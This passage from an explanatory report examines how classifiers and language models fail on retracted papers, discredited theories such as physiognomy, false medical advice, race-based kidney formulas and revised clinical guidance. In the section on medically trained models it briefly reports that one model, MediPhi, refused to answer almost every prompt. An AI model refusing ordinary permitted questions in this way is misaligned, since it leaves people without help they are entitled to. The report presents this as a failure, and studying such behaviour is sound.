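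Even the best classifier is far too inaccurate for screening, as the study concludes. It caught 77.4 per cent of the fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 26.1 per cent of the genuine ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 papers of which 200 are retracted, if we generously assume that all 200 are fraudulent, the classifier would flag about 155 of them and about 26,000 genuine papers, so only six flags in a thousand would be correct. GPT OSS, which could use anything it had learned about actual retractions, would catch far fewer of the 200, but 39 per cent of its flags would be correct.

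That comparison reflects the fact that predicting a retraction and checking whether one has happened are different tasks. A classifier that reads only a paper's abstract, authors and journal gives it the same risk score before and after retraction, because those inputs stay the same. The score estimates how much the paper resembles others that journals have retracted, so a sound paper from an obscure journal can score high and never be retracted, while a retracted paper can score low. Chen and colleagues warn that a predicted risk does not establish that a paper is unreliable or fraudulent, and that nobody should use their system to reject papers automatically. An editor or reader of a published paper should check for a retraction notice first. A risk score is more useful before publication, when there is no notice to find.

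### Classifiers built on a discredited theory

In the cases so far, developers could in principle supply the missing refutation by adding a retraction notice or a fact-check to the classifier's input. This isn't possible for some classifiers, because their task itself assumes the refuted claim. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024), Andrews, Smart and Birhane discuss systems that revive physiognomy, the discredited theory that faces reveal character. One example is a classifier meant to tell criminals from other people by their photographs.

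A developer could train a classifier on police photographs of people with convictions, labelled "criminal", and portraits of other people from company websites, labelled "not criminal". The classifier might be right 90 per cent of the time on new photographs from the same sources.

Training the classifier on photographs of faces could not have revealed that physiognomy is wrong. The inputs are pixels, while the evidence against physiognomy is in books and papers. The labels record who has a conviction, not whether a face can show it. The classifier can only output "convicted" or "not convicted", so it has no way to indicate that a face doesn't show whether someone has a conviction. More photographs would not help, because each would come with one of the same two labels.

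The classifier's 90 per cent accuracy does not prove the critics wrong, because it only shows that something in the photographs correlates with the labels. People smile more in company portraits than in police photographs, and the lighting, background and clothes differ too. A classifier could use any of these differences and learn nothing about faces, much as BERT used "did not" in FEVER without checking any facts. It would also score well on more photographs from the same sources, because they would contain the same differences.

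A better test would use photographs of everybody taken in the same room, with the same camera and expression. If accuracy fell to the level of guessing, that would show that the classifier had been detecting the source of the picture. Even if some accuracy remained, it would not establish the theory, because a conviction depends not only on what a person did but also on where the police patrol, whom they arrest and who can afford a good lawyer. Poverty, injury and age can also affect both appearance and the chance of conviction. To support physiognomy, the developer would need evidence that facial features indicate a disposition to crime after accounting for all of these factors, which a high score on labelled photographs does not provide.

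A language model trained on text about physiognomy might generate an objection when asked to judge a stranger's honesty from a portrait. The photograph classifier cannot do this, so its developer has to know that physiognomy has been refuted before deciding to build it.

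## Reliability in medicine and evidence reviews

Medical text mixes current advice with advice that doctors have since abandoned. Language models trained on it now summarise patients' notes, answer patients' questions and help researchers combine trial results. If a model fails to recognise a false claim in any of these tasks, it may repeat the claim to somebody who will act on it.

### False advice in discharge notes

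Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested how easily false advice gets past a model in a study that The Lancet Digital Health published in February 2026. They put more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, using three collections of text:

- real discharge notes, which hospitals write when a patient leaves, each with one false recommendation that doctors had added
- health myths that people had posted on Reddit
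- 300 short cases that doctors had written and checked

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives an example from the first collection, a note telling patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. In the neutral version of the test, the researchers asked the models whether the text contained anything medically incorrect. The models accepted false claims 32 per cent of the time, according to Science-Based Medicine. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the rate was 46.1 per cent for discharge notes and 8.9 per cent for Reddit myths.

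Only the Reddit myths were debunked claims in the sense used here. Doctors had invented the false advice in the notes, so nobody had refuted it, just as nobody had refuted bixonimania before its inventors were exposed. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that a claim's wording affects the models more than whether it is correct. The gap between notes and posts doesn't establish that, because the two collections contained different claims. Models may have rejected the myths because they had learned the published refutations. But they also accepted relatively few of the false claims in the doctors' short cases, so novelty cannot be the whole explanation. Putting the Reddit myths into discharge notes, and the invented advice into Reddit posts, would separate the effect of wording from the effect of earlier refutation.

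Better evidence about wording comes from prompts that kept the claim the same and changed only how they introduced it. Acceptance rose from 32 to 35 per cent when the prompt said a senior doctor endorsed the claim, and to 34 per cent when it warned that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences. Acceptance fell by almost 20 points when the prompt said many people supported the claim, probably because the models treated that phrase as a sign of dubious advice. They might have rejected good advice for the same reason, but the study could not measure this because every text contained a false claim. The models did show signs of excessive suspicion, reporting a logical fallacy in up to 62 per cent of neutral prompts, which were not meant to contain one.

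Larger models generally did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45 per cent of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted under 25 per cent. GPT-4o accepted 10.6 per cent. However, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model did better than many larger ones.

University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* found that models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted none of the claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. The study doesn't show why the specialised models did worse. Training on clinical text may teach a model to treat clinical style as a sign of accuracy, or the specialised models may have been weaker to begin with.

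These rates come from models that researchers had told to look for errors. A hospital that uses a model to summarise notes would not normally give that instruction, and without it, correction suppression could make the failure more common.

### Race-based formulas and beliefs

Other false claims in medicine were once official. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. The standard formula of 2009 was

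eGFR = μ × min(Scr/σ, 1)^β₁ × max(Scr/σ, 1)^β₂ × γ^age × δ (if female) × ε (if Black),

where eGFR is the estimated filtration rate, Scr is the creatinine level and the Greek letters are constants. The last constant, ε, was 1.159. If the rest of the formula gave 55, a Black patient's result would be 64. A result that stays below 60 usually means chronic kidney disease, so the adjustment could hide the disease.

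One common justification for adjusting for race was that Black people have more muscle and therefore more creatinine. Medical societies rejected the adjustment, and a new formula without race appeared in 2021. When the American hospital group Mass General Brigham made the change, it reclassified one in three of its Black patients, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*.

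Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked four chatbots nine questions about race-based medical formulas and beliefs, putting each question to each chatbot five times. All four repeated discredited claims in some of their answers.

| Subject | What the chatbots answered |
|---|---|
| Kidney function | ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended adjusting for race, and defended this with the claim about muscle |
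| Lung capacity | All gave race-based answers, but only when the question mentioned race |
| Skin thickness | All described a difference between Black and white people that does not exist |
| Pain threshold | GPT-4 was right every time, while Claude sometimes described biological differences |
| Brain size | All correctly answered that there is no difference |

The chatbots did best on the notorious racist claim about brain size, which people have publicly refuted many times. They did worse on technical matters such as kidney function, where the older medical literature presents adjustment for race as routine. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback during training may have corrected the answers to the most sensitive questions.

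Retests of later models gave mixed results. In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) asked two models to rate 11 false statements about racial biology that an earlier study had put to 222 medical trainees. Gemini Pro rated 24 per cent of them as at least possibly true, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4 and 12 per cent for the trainees. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* put Omiye's questions to Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2. The model rejected the false premises about lung capacity and brain size but still made some of the old errors in other answers.

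In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the refuted adjustment in their own estimates. They invented 20,000 patients and asked each model to estimate the patients' filtration rates from their age, sex, race and creatinine level. They then fitted the 2009 formula to the answers to find each model's value for ε.

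| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of 2009 | 1.159 | 97.4 |
| Formula of 2021 | None | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 111.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 108.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 96.2 |

GPT-4 almost exactly reproduced the refuted race adjustment, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied a larger one. Testing models on calculations can catch a model that would reject the adjustment if asked about it but still applies it. The method may also overstate the problem, because listing the patient's race in the prompt implies that race is relevant. GPT-4 also made a separate error, with estimates that averaged about 20 per cent above those of the current formula across all patients.

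These retests cover models from 2023 and 2024, so current chatbots may give quite different answers.

### When the evidence or the guidance changes

Most changes in medical advice attract far less attention. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 questions on which Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, had changed its verdict. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence that long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but a 2019 update found that they may help slightly. Eight models had to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" without searching. They gave the outdated verdict for 32 to 41 per cent of the questions.

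These percentages are less bad than they sound, because a model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would give the outdated one a third of the time. The older verdict was also "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions, so a model that always gave that answer would seem outdated 46 per cent of the time. But Vladika and colleagues also found that the models' explanations often cited old reviews, which is better evidence of outdated knowledge than the percentages.

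*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separated outdated answers from random mistakes. Each of its 721 questions offered the current recommendation, an older one, two plausible recommendations that neither guideline had made, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7 per cent of the time, the older one 15.1 per cent, and the other two 2.9 per cent combined. It picked the older recommendation about ten times as often, on average, as each of the other two, which is strong evidence that many of its errors came from guidance that was once correct.

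The models did even worse with dates. When Guan and colleagues asked what the older guideline had recommended, the models were only a quarter to a half as accurate as they had been for the current one. The researchers also asked about the same pairs of recommendations for every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 3.6 per cent of cases. A model can therefore give the current recommendation without being able to identify when the old one was replaced.

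Giving models the new guidance solves only part of the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 revisions, and asked for the current advice. Another language model judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included every important part of the revision.

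| Model | Recognised the change (%) | Clinically correct (%) | Applied it fully (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

An answer might, for example, name the new treatment but leave out which patients should receive it. Some omissions are harmless, so two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers to see how many omissions were harmful. They found that 144 answers did not fully apply the revision, and 61 of those were clinically wrong.

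Few of these revisions were reversals. The most common kind added a recommendation (541 cases), while 75 removed one and 73 replaced one. Qwen3-4B fully applied 72 per cent of the removals but only 41 per cent of the replacements, although it recognised nearly all of the replacements. Dropping old advice may be easier than replacing it correctly, but the difference could also reflect the length of a complete answer, since longer recommendations were harder to apply fully.

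Outdated answer keys can also make an up-to-date model look worse. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on current American cancer guidelines. Its score on lung cancer cases with current answers rose from 44.8 to 58.4 per cent. Its score on lung cancer questions from an older test fell from 32.7 to 23.2 per cent, which they attribute to outdated answers in the key. That may not fully explain the drop, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored over 80 per cent on the same old questions. Either those models still give answers based on the older guidance, or the key is less outdated than it seems.

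### One retracted trial in an evidence review

An evidence review gathers the trials on a question and often pools their results into a single estimate. Doctors and guideline committees rely on these estimates, so one bad trial can affect the treatment of patients who were not in it.

Suppose that four trials have tested whether an invented drug prevents heart attacks, and that a journal has retracted the fourth because its data were fabricated. A research team uses a language model to help with its review. The retracted trial could get through at each stage:

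1. Search. The database returns the original article, or an unmarked copy of it, without the retraction notice.
2. Screening. The model reads the title and abstract, which fit the question as well as they did before the retraction.
3. Extraction. The model copies the numbers of patients and heart attacks accurately from the paper.
4. Appraisal. The model looks for weaknesses in the trial's design. A fabricated trial can describe perfect methods, so it may get a better rating than an honest trial that reports its problems.
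5. Pooling. A program combines the results, giving the most weight to the most precise trials.

Models may be especially weak at the fourth stage. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) compared 24 models with published reviews and found that the models, unlike the human reviewers, were not sceptical of studies with flawed designs.

The invented figures below show what could happen at the fifth stage. A risk ratio of 0.90 means that patients on the drug had 10 per cent fewer heart attacks than other patients. The standard error measures the uncertainty in the logarithm of the ratio.

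| Trial | Risk ratio | Standard error | Weight (1 / standard error²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.15 | 44.4 |
| B | 1.05 | 0.20 | 25.0 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 25.0 |
| D (retracted) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 44.4 |

In the simplest method, the logarithm of the pooled ratio is

Σ (weight × log risk ratio) / Σ weight,

and its standard error is 1/√(Σ weight). With all four trials, the pooled risk ratio is 0.83, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.70 to 0.98. The drug seems to prevent about one heart attack in six. Without trial D, the ratio is 0.96 and the interval runs from 0.79 to 1.18, so there is no clear evidence that the drug works.

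A more cautious method allows the drug's true effect to differ between trials. Applied to all four trials, it gives an estimate of 0.84, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.09. The team would be less likely to announce a benefit, but the estimate would still be much too favourable.

Trial D can also affect the model's output indirectly. If the model summarises an older review that included the trial, it may report the figure of 0.83 without ever encountering the trial's name. Checking the titles of the papers the model cites would not reveal the problem, so somebody would have to check the trials behind the older review's estimate.

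### Which safeguards help

Looking up each paper in a retraction database is the most direct safeguard for a review. It doesn't depend on a model's recall, which matters because the models that Thelwall questioned directly missed most retracted papers. The best evidence that it works is that Consensus cited fewer retracted papers after its maker added retraction data, although the test was small and Consensus still cited some. Reviewers should run the check when they collect the trials and again just before publication, because a journal may retract a paper in between. The check cannot find retractions that journals never announced, or claims that later studies refuted without any retraction.

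A system needs dated sources to recognise changes in guidance. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization updated its guideline on chronic hepatitis B. The researchers wrote five cases in which the old and new guidelines called for different treatment. Agreement with the new guideline was 51 per cent when GPT-4 relied on its training and 91 per cent when it received the document. Five cases are very few, but the improvement is large and has an obvious cause.

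Models are less reliable when they have to find the right document themselves. In Guan and colleagues' test of search tools, one tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance from 79.7 to 85.3 per cent, while another lowered it to 76.6. In one failure, the model had retrieved the correct guideline but also other pages that conflicted with it. Telling the model to prefer newer evidence may not be enough either. When Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B such an instruction, it repeated outdated advice in 4.3 per cent of answers, down from 5.9, but it was no more likely to apply revisions in full. The newest document also isn't always the best, as the rewritten CDC page on vaccines and autism showed.

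A user can also ask a model directly about a claim's status. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to rate the evidence behind medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Six gave no usable ratings when asked without examples. The other 16 had a median accuracy of 22 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activity was right 47 per cent of the time, although it relied largely on the wording of the claims.

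That discouraging result is weak evidence about how models handle debunked claims. Most of the ratings in the answer key came from an automatic score for the quality of a single trial, which a reader could hardly guess from one sentence about the trial's findings. The collection also included 395 medical practices that later trials had overturned, and the key gave these the rating they had seemed to deserve before the reversal, so a model would have lost marks for correctly rating the evidence for an overturned practice as very low. Asking a model whether a claim has been debunked is still worthwhile, provided the user also asks for the date and source of any refutation and checks them.

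General warnings have a limited effect. *Multi model assurance analysis* tested six models on 300 cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in up to 83 per cent of cases, and a cautionary prompt made this less common but did not eliminate it, according to Medical Economics (2025). Telling models they could refuse also helped in the drug-name test by Chen and colleagues, though those models already had the relevant fact.

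HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a proposal by two Cambridge psychologists to fine-tune a model on false health claims while instructing it to produce misinformation. The aim is for the model to learn to tell such claims from true ones when the instruction is absent. Developers should test this carefully, because in Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, training on even one false fact made models more likely to accept others.

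Expert review is the usual final safeguard against a model's errors, but it can miss many of them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 16 clinics in Kenya where clinicians used a language model that commented on their notes during consultations. A panel of doctors later reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. The model had given actively harmful advice in 115 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record. In 118 other cases, the final record no longer contained a risk that had been present in the clinician's first notes. The tool therefore helped about as often as it gave harmful advice. The clinicians were busy and left their notes unchanged in 62 per cent of consultations. Review will probably work better when the reviewer has a specific claim to check and a source to check it against.

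### Missed refutations and wrongful dismissals

Every safeguard that catches more debunked claims is likely to cast doubt on some sound ones. Suppose that a claim has probability p of having been refuted. Let M be the harm done if a system lets a refuted claim stand, and D the harm done if it dismisses a sound one. Dismissing the claim does less harm on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + M).

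If a missed refutation would do nine times as much harm as a wrongful dismissal, the system should dismiss the claim when the probability that it has been refuted is above 10 per cent. If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. The size of each harm depends on who is using the system and what they can do with the answer.

Accepting a debunked claim and rejecting a sound one can both do a patient serious harm. A parent who hears that the MMR vaccine causes autism may leave a child unprotected, and a patient who hears that a sound treatment has been debunked may stop taking it. Patients have few ways to check what they are told. Wang and colleagues' test on questions about cancer showed that wrongly dismissing sound claims is a real danger. A chatbot should therefore reject a claim firmly only when it can cite a good refutation. If the evidence is unsettled, it should describe the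 claim as contested and advise the patient not to change a treatment before talking to a doctor.

Clinicians can check warnings but have little time to do so, and if most warnings are wrong, they will learn to ignore them all, including the correct ones. It makes sense to interrupt a consultation only when the possible harm is serious, and to show the old recommendation, the new one and the date of the change. Less urgent doubts can go in a note to read later. Systems need to handle contested claims differently from refuted ones, because when guidelines disagree, a doctor may have good reasons to choose either of two treatments.

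A reviewer has more time, and a missed retraction can mislead everyone who relies on the review. Looking up a flagged paper takes a minute, so the system should flag papers even when the chance of a retraction is small. Excluding a paper requires much stronger grounds. If the team in the example had wrongly dropped trial A as well as trial D, the pooled risk ratio would have been 0.97, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.28. The estimate would barely have moved but would have been less precise. Wrongful exclusions could do more damage if they mostly affected trials from little-known institutions or low-ranked journals, as the biases in Pub-Guard-LLM suggest they might.

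The team should therefore exclude a trial only after reading the retraction notice. If the journal retracted the trial because somebody had published the same results twice, the data may be sound and should count once. If the notice leaves it unclear whether the data are reliable, the team can publish the pooled estimate with and without the trial.
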